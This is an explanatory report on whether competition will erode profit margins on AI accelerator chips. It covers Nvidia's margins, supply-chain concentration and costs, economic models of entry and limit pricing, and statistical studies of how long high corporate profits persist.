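# Profit margins on AI chips: whether competition erodes them, and how long that takes

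## What hardware margins are and who earns them

AI accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. Most of them come from Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and pays other firms to make them. The business is very profitable. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods it sold. A few suppliers make the machines that print the chips, the processors and the memory, and some have even fewer rivals than Nvidia.

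Textbook economics predicts that profits like these attract other firms, whose added supply lowers prices until the extra profit is gone. How well that prediction fits AI hardware, and over how many years, depends partly on who sells what to whom and partly on what the profit figures measure.

### One accelerator, from the scanner to the cloud

Nvidia's B200 chip belongs to its Blackwell generation, which preceded the Vera Rubin systems it now ships. Making the chip starts with a scanner from the Dutch company ASML, which uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The two other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have never brought an EUV machine to market, according to the OECD's 2025 survey of the supply chain, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

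TSMC, in Taiwan, buys the scanners. It is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design, and it prints the two large processor dies in each B200. The OECD puts TSMC's share of contracts for the most advanced chips at 90%, and TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology.

The dies need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so a B200 also carries 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging, also done mostly by TSMC, then joins the processor and memory on a thin slab of silicon wiring. If the finished package fails its test, the processor and memory inside it are wasted.

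Nvidia sells its chips mostly inside boards and racks that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro complete. Its biggest customers are "hyperscalers", companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run enormous data centres and rent out computing time. They brought in $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, a little over half, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

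The B200 is a merchant chip, which any buyer can purchase. The cloud companies are Nvidia's best customers, but they are also its likeliest competitors because they design custom chips, which are accelerators for their own use. They usually do this with a partner, as Google does with Broadcom on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) mapped the twenty largest AI firms for the Bank for International Settlements in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*. They found that ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix mostly keep to their own layer of the supply chain, while the American cloud giants work in most or all layers, including chips.

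Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few sellers each layer has as of July 2026. The yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index: square each supplier's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. A lone seller scores 10,000, ten equal sellers score 1,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The last column of the table adds what Nvidia pays each layer for one B200, an estimate from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware.)

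| Layer | Leading supplier | Share | Index | Cost in one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | inside the prices below |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% | none | $900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57% | 4,174 | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | $1,100 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | none | sells for $30,000–40,000 |
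| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 1,410 | buyers |

Two layers lack an index because Akimitsu had only the leading share. For accelerators, the index must be at least about 7,400 (86 squared) if the analysts' estimate of 86% is right. The fabrication figure is less certain because it is a whole country's share and Akimitsu credits it to a 2021 report. The rest of the B200's $6,400 cost is about $1,000 for packages that fail (Epoch's range is $420 to $1,700) and about $500 for power delivery, the circuit board and assembly.

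Akimitsu warns that a firm with a high market share may still be unable to raise its price if entry is easy or the buyer is powerful. On Nvidia's B200, for example, TSMC is close to a monopolist in two production steps but collects about $2,000 per chip, while the memory makers, whose market has a much lower concentration index, collect $2,900. Nvidia is left with between $24,000 and $34,000. The suppliers' revenue includes their own margins, so part of Nvidia's cost is other firms' profit. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study, describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies with high margins and substantial barriers to entry, and chip manufacturing as an especially clear case.

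### From gross margin to rent

A chip that costs $2,500 to make and sells for $10,000 has a gross margin of 75%, because the seller keeps $7,500 of the price after direct costs. The price is 1/(1 − m) times the direct cost, where m is the margin, so a 50% margin means a price of twice the cost, 75% means four times, and 80% means five times. A fall in margin from 80% to 75% therefore takes a price cut of a fifth if costs stay the same. Nvidia's B200 has a margin of around 80% on the chip alone. Nvidia as a whole earns a lower margin, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that most Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks whose other parts carry lower margins.

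None of these figures include research costs. Epoch AI leaves them out of its $6,400 estimate because the estimate covers only manufacturing. Operating margin does include them, since it is the share of revenue left after direct costs, research, sales and administration.

Gross margin leaves out design costs, which can determine whether a firm makes any profit. Suppose a firm spends $3 billion designing the $10,000 chip from the example above. Its gross margin is 75% however many it sells. If it sells a million, its gross profit is $7.5 billion, which leaves $4.5 billion after design costs. If it sells 400,000, its gross profit is $3 billion, which covers the design costs and leaves no profit.

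Subtracting operating expenses currently lowers Nvidia's margin only a little. These expenses were $9.2 billion in the quarter, about 8% of revenue, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion and an operating margin of 67%. That margin probably slightly understates the profitability of the chips now on sale, because they were developed on earlier, smaller budgets and much of the present spending is for chips that will sell in later years. A rival with the same gross margin and operating expenses but a twentieth of the sales would lose a lot of money.

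Margins also leave out capital. Return on capital is a year's operating profit, usually after tax, divided by the money invested in plants, machines and inventory. Two imaginary firms that each earn $5 billion on $10 billion of sales have the same 50% margin. One designs chips and has $5 billion of capital, so its return is 100% a year. The other runs fabrication plants, which cost tens of billions of dollars each at the leading edge, and has $50 billion of capital, so its return is 10%.

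Economists care here about economic rent, the profit above what it takes to keep resources in their present use. If investors would accept 10% a year, the plant owner in the example earns no rent and the chip designer earns $4.5 billion. Companies don't report rent, so it has to be estimated, and risk makes that harder because a firm can't recover its design spending when a chip fails. According to the OECD, Intel, which for years dominated the main processors in PCs, tried to design a rival GPU and won only a very small share of the market. Firms will take such risks only if the successes earn enough to make up for the failures, so part of what looks like rent on a successful chip is compensation for risk. Gross margin is calculated before research spending and doesn't adjust for risk, so it overstates rent most for firms that spend heavily on design relative to their sales.

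### Where a high margin can come from

Some rent comes from scarcity. Buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make this year, and the price rises until enough of them give up or wait. This rent has moved around the supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC added capacity, and the bottleneck moved to memory, where Epoch expects it to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Processor wafers were less of a problem, because the four designers used only about 11% of the leading-edge supply and could outbid the makers of phones and PCs for more.

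A scarcity rent should disappear once capacity catches up with demand, even if no new company enters the market, because existing makers can supply the extra output. But they have to want to build that capacity. A sole supplier may prefer to keep supply slightly short, in which case the high margin is due to a lack of rivals rather than the shortage itself.

Another source of high margins is a lead in innovation. A firm whose chip does more work per dollar or per watt can charge more for it, and the OECD thinks high profits in these markets can, at least at first, be seen as a reward for research. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024. This kind of margin shrinks when a rival's chip becomes as good, while extra capacity does little to reduce it. New accelerators typically arrive every one or two years, so the leader has to earn the margin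 again with each generation. Margins should therefore be high on the newest chips and low on those that rivals have matched.

Margins can also come from barriers to entry, meaning anything that lets an incumbent earn rent without drawing in a successful competitor. The OECD lists very high capital requirements, economies of scale and long lead times, and adds software for chip design. Customers have years of programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software environment, which run on Nvidia's chips, and a customer who leaves may have to replace the whole system at significant expense. If barriers are the source of the margin, it should survive ample capacity, and even a rival chip of equal quality, because the rival can't reach a profitable scale or customers won't switch.

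The three explanations are hard to tell apart during a shortage. Prices are high, order books are full, and a 75% margin in 2026 fits any of the three or a mixture. The causes also reinforce each other. A chip plant takes years to build, which prolongs a shortage and deters entrants, who can't know what the market will be like when the plant opens. But a shortage can also help newcomers. The OECD notes that several smaller data-centre operators won large orders because AI developers were taking whatever computing capacity they could find.

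### Erosion, relocation and lost share

People who ask whether competition is catching up with Nvidia can mean different events. Erosion is a fall in a supplier's margin caused by competing supply. A rival offers something comparable, and the incumbent cuts its price to keep the sale. The textbook prediction is about this event.

Relocation looks the same in the incumbent's accounts, but the margin falls because another firm in the chain charges more, and the total rent doesn't shrink. Memory makers are the obvious candidates to capture that rent. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. A rise in an input's price lifts total cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, a rule that Akimitsu uses to show why even expensive gallium hardly affects the cost of a chip. Memory's share is large enough to matter.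 For a chip with a 75% gross margin and memory at 63% of its cost, a 50% rise in memory prices would reduce the margin to 67% if the chip's own price stayed the same, even without a rival accelerator.

Epoch's figures don't prove that this has happened, though. Newer chips carry far more memory (the B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100), so spending on memory can rise even if the price per gigabyte doesn't. The error ranges for the 2024 and 2025 shares are also wide and overlap at their extremes.

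A market leader can lose share without losing margin. Suppose it sells 90 of the 100 accelerators sold in a year, and then the market doubles while its share drops to 60%. It now sells 120, a third more than before, and it can charge the same price if its remaining customers have no alternative. Custom chips could have this effect. A cloud company that builds accelerators for its own use enters the market and takes sales from Nvidia, but it doesn't give other buyers a cheaper alternative to bargain with.

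A gross margin alone is not enough to tell why it changed. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the quarter after its latest reported one, down about three points, according to secwatch.observer. A price cut of roughly 12% would produce that drop if costs stayed the same, as would a cost increase of roughly 13% if prices stayed the same. Selling more complete racks, which contain more bought-in parts, would also lower the margin, even if neither Nvidia nor its suppliers changed their prices. Distinguishing between these causes requires data on the prices Nvidia charges its customers and the prices its suppliers charge it.

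## Economic theory: when high margins attract competitors

Rivals enter a market if they expect to earn back the cost of entry at the prices they will face after entering, so another firm's high margin is not enough on its own to attract them. Even in the simplest model of entry, where all firms are identical and none has a head start, a high margin can last.

### How many firms a market can hold

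Suppose buyers spend a fixed total, S, on a product whatever its price, so that doubling the price halves the quantity they buy (unit-elastic demand). In Cournot competition, named after the French economist who described it in 1838, n identical firms each decide how much to make, and the price settles where everything sells. Making more lowers the price for everyone, but each firm counts only the loss on its own sales, so a firm with half the market holds back more than one with a tenth of it. The price is c/(1 − 1/n), where c is the cost of making one unit, so the gross margin is 1/n. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) sets out these formulas in a short restatement of John Sutton's work.

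If n firms split total sales of S equally, each sells S/n and keeps 1/n of that after variable costs, which leaves S/n² to cover F, the fixed cost of being in the market. Firms keep entering as long as S/n² exceeds F, so entry stops near n = √(S/F).

If total sales S are 400 and each firm's fixed cost F is 4, the market has room for ten firms with a margin of 10%. Each sells 40 and earns 4 before fixed costs. If F is 100, there is room for two firms with a margin of 50%. Each sells 200 and earns 100 before fixed costs. Firms in both markets just cover their fixed costs, so neither market contains any rent, although the margin in the second is five times that in the first. A third firm would stay out of the second market despite the 50% margin, because it would earn only 400/9, or about 44, against a fixed cost of 100.

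Profit per firm also falls with the number of firms under other assumptions. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, shows this for a wide range of models, including ones where firms set prices and sell different varieties. The margin is less predictable. If buyers' tastes differ enough, some markup survives even with an unlimited number of sellers. If products are identical and firms compete on price, two firms are enough to push the price down to cost, unless they collude. Polo shows that colluding firms can hold the monopoly price as long as there are no more than 1/(1 − δ) of them, where δ is the weight they put on next period's profit relative to this period's. With δ at 0.8, the limit is five firms, so several suppliers can enter a colluding market before margins erode.

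Competition between firms with equal costs can't explain a margin as high as Nvidia's, because even two such firms bring it down to 50%. If costs differ, each firm's margin in the same model equals its market share. A leader with 75% of sales earns a 75% margin, and its only rival earns 25%. The leader's unit cost must then be a third of the rival's. Cost here can mean cost per unit of computing, so a much better chip has the same effect as a much cheaper one. With S at 400, the rival earns only 25 before fixed costs, so it stays out if F is higher than that. Nvidia's estimated 86% share and roughly 75% margin are fairly close to this pattern, but that is weak evidence for the model, because economists assume unit-elastic demand mostly to simplify the algebra.

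### When research spending grows with the market

By this formula, market growth should increase competition. If the market quadruples and F stays the same, the number of firms doubles and the margin halves. Nvidia's revenue has roughly doubled in a year, so by this reasoning there should already be room for new rivals.

John Sutton objected in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms choose part of F. Technology determines the cost of a minimum-sized factory, but firms set their advertising and research budgets according to what rivals spend and how much there is to win. Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the escalating cost is mostly advertising, and later extended it to research.

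If S in the two-firm market grows tenfold, from 400 to 4,000, and F stays at 100, there is room for six firms and the margin falls to about 17%. But if the two leaders also raise their research budgets tenfold, and any newcomer must match them to sell anything, F rises to 1,000, there is still room for only two firms, and the margin stays at 50%.

Leading firms have a reason to spend more as a market grows, because a bigger market makes any given lead worth more. Polo illustrates this with a model by Richard Schmalensee in which the price is fixed and firms compete only through spending. Each firm's market share is its spending raised to a power γ, divided by the sum of all firms' spending raised to the same power. If γ is 1 or less, outspending rivals wins few customers, and the number of firms keeps rising as the market grows. If γ is between 1 and 2, the number of firms can never exceed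 γ/(γ − 1), which is three when γ is 1.5. At that γ, a market with an entry fee of 4 and a total gross profit of 400 has room for 2.8 firms, and one with a hundred times the gross profit has room for 2.998. Without the spending contest, the same two markets would hold 100 and 10,000 firms.

The argument depends on how strongly customers respond when one firm outspends another. Sutton calls his measure of this response alpha, and *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, describes it as a firm's power to leverage its research. Alpha is plausibly high for accelerators, because data-centre operators can measure a chip's performance and have little reason to buy the worse of two chips at the same price.

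In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the number of firms rises with the size of the market to about three, then slowly declines as the remaining firms spend heavily on quality. Prices rise, but quality rises faster, so buyers are better off. This is some defence of high margins, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules* offers a similar one for chip manufacturing. It describes each new generation of manufacturing technology as a new race that can unseat the leader, as when TSMC overtook Intel. That example shows that leadership can change, but it is weak support for the stronger claim that leadership resets with every generation.

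In the models behind Sutton's argument, firms' spending uses up their gross profit. With three firms and γ at 1.5, each firm spends its entire share, a third of the industry's gross profit. Nvidia's operating expenses take only about 8% of its revenue, so Sutton's argument can explain why it has few rivals but not, by itself, why its operating margin is 67%. Part of the gap may arise because a newcomer has to spend much more than Nvidia does now, since it starts without Nvidia's accumulated designs and software. The rest must come from a shortage, or from advantages that a rival can't buy with a matching budget.

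### Pricing under the threat of entry

The models so far do not include a firm that entered the market first. A real incumbent can set its price knowing that the price affects how quickly rivals enter. *A Dynamic Limit Pricing Model of the Firm* (Caputo, 2012) recounts that early work gave the incumbent two options. It could charge the price that maximised current profit and lose market share over time, or charge the "limit price", just low enough to keep all rivals out.

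*Dynamic limit pricing* (Gaskins, 1971) models an incumbent that can change its price over time. Rivals enter at a rate proportional to the gap between the current price and the limit price, which equals the rivals' average cost. If there are few rivals at the start, the incumbent does best to set a high price and lower it gradually to the limit price. Entry then stops, and the rivals already in the market stay permanently.

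In a hypothetical market of 100,000 chips a year, the incumbent makes them for $10,000 each and its rivals need $25,000 to break even. For every $1,000 that the price exceeds $25,000, rivals gain one percentage point of the market per year, so the incumbent loses 15 points a year at $40,000 and five at $30,000. Over four years, it earns $9.3 billion at the higher price and $7.4 billion at the lower one. Over seven years, the lower price earns slightly more, $11.9 billion against $11.6 billion. If rivals grew half as fast, the higher price would remain more profitable for twelve years. The slower rivals enter, the longer a high margin is worth the lost share.

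Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, point out that the entrants in Gaskins's model look only at today's profit and ignore future prices. That is an odd way to decide on an investment that takes years to pay off. When Berck and Perloff give the entrants correct foresight and keep the rest of the model, the price still starts high, but it then falls below the limit price, stays there until the last rival has left, and rises back to the limit price. The incumbent never has to sell below its own cost, because its cost is lower than its rivals'. In the paper's numerical example, the number of small rivals heads towards 50 if entrants are short-sighted, but with foresight it never exceeds 20 and is zero after 298 periods.

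A margin can last forever in this second version. In the chip example, the incumbent would end up as the only seller, charging $25,000 at a gross margin of 60%, and only its rivals' higher cost would stop it from charging more. Berck and Perloff's result also needs strong assumptions. The incumbent must be able to commit to its whole future price path in advance. It must also never run out of capacity, which an accelerator company that depends on TSMC and three memory makers can't guarantee.

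### Capacity as a deterrent

Entrants who look ahead care less about the incumbent's current price than about what it would do after entry. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, starts from the premise that an established firm's earlier decisions shape what a newcomer expects, and that the firm will try to exploit this. Building a factory is one such decision, because the money is spent whether or not anyone enters.

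Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent would build more capacity than it needed and leave some idle, as a threat to flood the market if a rival entered. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, summarises a flaw that Dixit found in this argument. Flooding the market would also hurt the incumbent, so it would choose not to do it once a rival had entered. A rival who understands this will ignore the threat, so capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would want to use it afterwards.

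Building capacity early can still deter entry, because a firm that has already paid for its plant spends less on each additional unit. In the earlier example, where S is 400, a unit might cost 20, half for the plant and half for running it. If neither firm has built a plant, each takes half of sales and earns 100 before fixed costs. If the incumbent has already built its plant, each additional unit costs it only 10, while the entrant still faces a cost of 20. The price then settles at 30 instead of 40, the incumbent takes two-thirds of sales, and the entrant earns about 44 before fixed costs. A rival with a fixed cost of 60 would enter in the first case and stay out in the second. The incumbent would use only about nine units of capacity after entry, so building more than that would not add to the deterrent.

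Dixit's model ignores delays and treats the rules of competition after entry as known, according to *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of University of Ferrara lecture slides. But in the model in Deneckere and Faith's *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (2000), deterrence arises because firms need time to build, and the incumbent may hold idle capacity.

The assumption that the incumbent has enough capacity to serve an entrant's potential customers fits AI hardware worst. During a shortage, the incumbent has no spare capacity because every unit it can make already has a buyer. An incumbent can also reserve the output of a supplier that its rivals need, as Nvidia does through large purchase commitments. This works differently from the threats in Spence's and Dixit's models, which lower the price a rival expects after entry, because a rival that can't get memory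 or packaging has nothing to sell at any price.

### Can the threat of entry be enough?

William Baumol, working with John Panzar and Robert Willig, argued that a single supplier can be forced to price as if it had competitors, as long as entry is free and leaving costs nothing (Baumol 1982, *Contestable Markets*). If the supplier charged more than its average cost, an outsider could enter, undercut it, collect the profit and leave before it responded. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. In such a market, a high market share, and even a long period without entry, may be a sign that the incumbent is keeping its prices down.

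The result depends on whether an entrant can recover its entry costs when it leaves, and Polo gives a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose equipment costs 100 and lasts five periods, the market takes ten units per period, and each unit costs 10 to run. An entrant who plans to stay for one period and then resell the equipment at its full remaining value needs to recover only 20 from sales, so the incumbent can't charge more than 12 a unit. If the equipment resells for half its remaining value, the ceiling rises to 16. If it has no resale value, the entrant must recover all 100 in one period and the ceiling is 20. The drop in resale value alone raises the incumbent's maximum gross margin from 17% to 38% to 50%.

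Airlines were the favourite example of a market where the threat of entry keeps prices low, because an airline that leaves can resell its aircraft, but a chip designer can't resell a failed design. In *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, Stiglitz (1987) centres his reply on such unrecoverable, or sunk, costs and adds that research spending is mostly sunk. He shows that even a small sunk cost can deter entry. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, entry has a sunk cost of 1, and both firms would cut prices to cost after entry. The entrant would lose its 1, so it stays out, and the monopolist keeps charging the monopoly price. The fiercer the competition an entrant expects, the safer the incumbent is. High profits don't necessarily attract entry, because an entrant cares about its own profit after entry, which can be negative even when the incumbent's current profit is very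 large. In this case a government subsidy that covers the entry cost can lower prices a lot, though Stiglitz doubts that governments could reliably identify the right cases.

Baumol conceded in 1982 that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered perfect contestability as a benchmark. Shepherd (1995), in *Contestability vs. Competition*, argued that the theory's three key assumptions are extremely strict and that two of them conflict.

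One part of Baumol's paper is more relevant to a fast-growing market. Suppose an incumbent builds capacity for 100 units now, at a cost of 100, and will need to add another 100 units later at the same cost. Because large plants are cheaper per unit, building all 200 at once in the later period would cost only 160. To recover both investments without attracting an entrant in the early period, the incumbent must charge at least 1 per unit in the later period. A newcomer could then build capacity for all 200 and profitably charge anything above 0.80. No set of prices lets the incumbent recover its costs and keep entrants out in both periods, even though replacing its existing plant is wasteful. But again the entrant must believe that the incumbent won't respond, and an incumbent that has already paid for its first plant would rather cut its price than leave the plant idle.

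### A buyer that designs its own chip

Unlike Stiglitz's entrant, a cloud company that designs an accelerator for its own data centres doesn't have to win customers in a price war, because it is its own customer. It has to decide whether the saving on each chip, multiplied by the number of chips, repays the design cost.

In a hypothetical case, a buyer spends $1 billion to design a custom chip that costs $20,000 to make and does 70% as much work as a $40,000 merchant chip. Each custom chip replaces 0.7 of a merchant chip, or $28,000 of spending, so it saves the buyer $8,000. The buyer needs 125,000 custom chips to recover the design cost ($1 billion / $8,000). Ignoring the performance difference would give 50,000, which is much too low. In general, the break-even number is D/(rP − C), where D is the design cost, r the custom chip's relative performance, P the merchant chip's price and C the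 custom chip's unit cost.

If the incumbent cuts its price by 20%, to $32,000, the merchant chips that one custom chip replaces cost $22,400. The saving drops to $2,400, and the number of custom chips a buyer needs to break even more than triples, to about 417,000.

| Case | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| Merchant price cut by 20% | $2,400 | about 417,000 |
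| Custom chip does 60% as much work | $4,000 | 250,000 |
| Half of all designs fail before production | $8,000 | 250,000 |
| Merchant price below about $28,600 | none | never |
| Merchant chips sold out and worth $60,000 to the buyer | $22,000 | about 45,000 |

The row on failed designs reflects an expected cost of $2 billion for each design that works. That may understate the entrant's cost. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, the full cost of entry including risk is far larger than the direct spending. The buyer also has to reach its break-even number of chips before newer chips make the design obsolete.

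The $28,600 in the table is a limit price in the traditional sense. Suppose the merchant chip costs its maker $10,000, which gives a 75% margin at a price of $40,000. The maker could charge just under $28,600 and keep a margin of about 65%, and no buyer would save money with a custom chip. With these inputs, the threat of custom chips limits the margin, but to a level that is still very high. Only a better or cheaper custom chip would lower that limit. If the custom chip did 90% as much work, the limit price would be about $22,200, for a margin of 55%.

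The incumbent may not want to cut its price even that far. Suppose it sells a million chips a year, and one buyer, who needs the equivalent of 140,000 of them, is about to start designing its own. If that buyer leaves, the incumbent's gross profit falls from $30 billion to $25.8 billion. Cutting the price by 20% for everyone would keep the buyer but reduce gross profit to $22 billion, while offering the discount to this buyer alone would leave $28.9 billion. A general cut is worthwhile only if the buyers who would otherwise leave account for more than about 27% of sales. Below that, the incumbent would do better to discount privately or let the buyers go, and its average margin may barely change as custom chips spread. Hyperscalers provide a little over half of Nvidia's revenue, so a general cut could become worthwhile, but only if Nvidia were about to lose a large part of their purchases.

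The discount also has to come before the buyer spends the $1 billion. After that, the buyer can't recover the money, so only the $20,000 unit cost of its own chip matters. A merchant price of $32,000 would have stopped the project at the start, but once the chip is finished, the price has to fall below $28,600 to win the buyer back.

A custom chip can save its buyer money and still waste resources. In this example, the merchant chip uses $10,000 of resources per unit of work, while the custom chip uses about $28,600 plus the cost of its design. The buyer gains by avoiding the incumbent's markup, but most of that gain is a transfer from the incumbent. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) describes a general tendency for entry to be worth more to the entrant than to society when it causes existing firms to produce less.

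### Entry while every supplier is sold out

All of the price effects above rely on the risk that the incumbent loses customers to rivals. The firms in Polo's Cournot model have no capacity limit, so each can always take a rival's customers by making more, which no firm can do in a shortage.

Suppose one supplier can make 100 chips a year and charges $40,000 each, a price at which buyers want 150. A competitor then enters with capacity for 20 more chips of equal quality. Buyers still want 30 more chips than the two companies can make, so both can sell their full output at $40,000 and neither has a reason to offer a discount. The incumbent's share falls from 100% to 83%, but its margin doesn't change. Prices come under pressure only when total capacity exceeds 150 chips a year.

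This reasoning assumes that sellers have kept the price below what the keenest buyers would pay, so that a queue forms. If the price had risen until the queue disappeared, 20 extra chips would lower it somewhat. But the newcomer has to add to the total supply of chips. If it designs a new accelerator that uses the same scarce memory and packaging, it mostly displaces other designers' chips, so total output and the price hardly change. Memory may become more expensive because more designers are bidding for it. The incumbent's margin could then fall as profit moves to memory suppliers, with no benefit to accelerator buyers.

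How long this lasts depends on how fast supply grows relative to demand. If buyers want 150 chips at the current price and that number grows by 40% a year, while supply starts at 100 and grows by 60%, a small shortage remains after three years (412 wanted, 410 made). A year later there is a surplus of about 80. During the first three years, entrants could take a third or a half of the market without forcing a price cut. In the fourth year they could force a steep one, because their design and plant costs are sunk and selling at any price above running costs is better than not selling.

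The shortage also makes entry more attractive. A buyer who can't get merchant chips weighs a custom chip against leaving the work undone, which cuts the break-even number from 125,000 to about 45,000 in the table's last row. High margins can therefore attract the most entrants during a shortage, when entry lowers margins least.

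## Statistical studies of how long high profits last

Economists have tested the textbook prediction by following the profit rates of hundreds of companies for decades. Most of these studies compare a company's profits in one period with its profits in a later one, without data on new competitors entering the market. They provide base rates for how often, how far and how quickly high profits have fallen in the past.

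### The persistence equation

Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) set the pattern for most later work. Its chapter *The persistence of profits above the norm* states the prediction in testable form. New shocks keep profits unequal in any single year, but in the long run each firm's profit rate should move towards one competitive level, apart from differences in risk.

The test fits one equation to each firm's record:

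π(t) = α + λπ(t−1) + error

Here π is the firm's profit rate in a given year relative to the economy-wide norm that year. A value of 0 is normal profit, and 0.5 is 50% above the norm. Measuring against the same year's norm removes most of the effect of booms and recessions. The constant α differs from firm to firm, λ is the persistence coefficient (the fraction of a temporary deviation that remains one year later), and the error is that year's good or bad luck.

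Without further luck, the profit rate settles at a long-run level of α/(1−λ), found by setting π(t) equal to π(t−1). If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, that level is 0.4. A firm that starts at 1.0, or twice the norm, moves to 0.7 after one year, 0.55 after two and 0.475 after three, so its distance from 0.4 halves every year. For any λ between 0 and 1, the half-life of that distance is ln 0.5 / ln λ years, which is 6.6 years when λ is 0.9.

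λ measures how fast the temporary part of a profit fades, and α/(1−λ) is the long-run level, the part that lasts. In data like these, a chip maker that held off custom chips and kept a 65% margin, as in the earlier example, would probably have a long-run level well above zero, whatever its λ.

The economist Paul Geroski derived the equation from a model of entry. In the model, profits depend on the threat of entry, which nobody can observe directly, and that threat depends on last year's profits. Substituting the second relation into the first removes the threat and leaves the equation above.

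Mueller studied the 1,000 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 and found that long-run profitability differed significantly from the norm for 67% of firms. Companies with persistently high profits tended to have large market shares and products that buyers did not treat as interchangeable, and both traits fit Nvidia. Mergers lowered the profits of firms that had been above the norm, so a company's profit rate can fall for reasons other than competition.

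### Fifty years of American manufacturers

Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, took the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1950 and followed them until 1999. Most earlier studies covered twenty years or less. She measured each company's profit rate as after-tax profit divided by total assets and compared it with the median of a far larger set of companies. She separated survivors, which had complete records up to 1999, from exiters, which disappeared before then.

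She began with 187 survivors and more than 300 exiters. She dropped about 40 survivors whose records contained extreme values, possibly accounting errors, and 45 exiters with less than ten years of data. She then removed every firm whose profits failed a standard statistical test of whether they settle around a fixed level, because α/(1−λ) is undefined when λ equals 1 and profits drift without limit. That left 85 survivors and 72 exiters, less than a third of the original 500.

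She sorted the firms in each group by their average profit rate in the first three years and split them into thirds. The top third of the survivors began 47% above the norm and had a long-run level 35% above it. The top third of the exiters began almost as high, at 45% above the norm, but had a long-run level only 9% above it. The mean λ was 0.34 for survivors and, for exiters, 0.19 in the paper's text but 0.23 in its tables.

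A λ of 0.34 implies a half-life of 0.64 years, or about eight months. Of the top survivors' 47-point lead, only 12 points were temporary. A firm with these average figures would be 39% above the norm after one year, 36% after two, and close to 35% from then on. The half-life therefore matters much less than the level at which profits settle. At this rate, a company like Nvidia would lose half of the temporary part of its excess profit in eight months, not half of the total. Nobody can estimate the size of the temporary part without a long record.

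The 53 firms in the two top thirds began, on average, 46% above the norm and had a long-run level 23% above it, so about half of their lead lasted. Firms that exited are under-represented in that average. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the original 500 lowers the long-run level to about 19% above the norm, so roughly 40% of the lead lasted. Outcomes also varied widely. Of the 53 firms, 37 had a long-run level above the norm, but only 19 were statistically significantly above it.

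Some of the decline would have happened without any competition, because some of the firms with the highest profits in the early 1950s were merely lucky. Most of the 72 firms that left the sample merged or sold themselves to another company rather than failing, and nine of the 72 had long-run profits significantly above the norm. Gschwandtner suggests that buyers may have wanted some of these firms because they performed well.

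### Newer firms and shorter periods

A sample fixed in 1950 misses every company founded later. *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) therefore splits the half-century into four overlapping periods and draws a new sample for each, so that companies such as Microsoft can be included. The table compares these results with those for survivors and exiters. The last column divides the long-run level by the starting level.

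| Sample | Mean λ | Top third at the start | Top third's long-run level | Share of the lead that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, 1950–99 | 0.34 | 47% above norm | 35% above norm | 74% |
| Exiters, from 1950 | 0.23 | 45% | 9% | 20% |
| 1950–72 | 0.22 | 39% | 15% | 38% |
| 1960–80 | 0.18 | 73% | 42% | 58% |
| 1970–90 | 0.02 | 95% | 43% | 45% |
| 1980–99 | 0.04 | 106% | 70% | 66% |

Mean λ fell almost to zero after 1970, which Gschwandtner attributes to stronger competition after the American economy opened to imports. But profits also became about five times as volatile between the earliest and latest periods, partly because of mergers. In 1970–90, 43% of the firms had a negative λ, meaning that good years tended to be followed by bad ones. Negative values lower the mean, so part of the fall may reflect erratic profits rather than faster entry.

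The long-run profit levels do not suggest that high profits became harder to keep. In the 1980–99 sample, 18 of 92 firms had a long-run level more than double the norm, compared with one of 88 in 1950–72. Firms that started the final period with high profits also tended to increase them, the reverse of the pattern before 1980.

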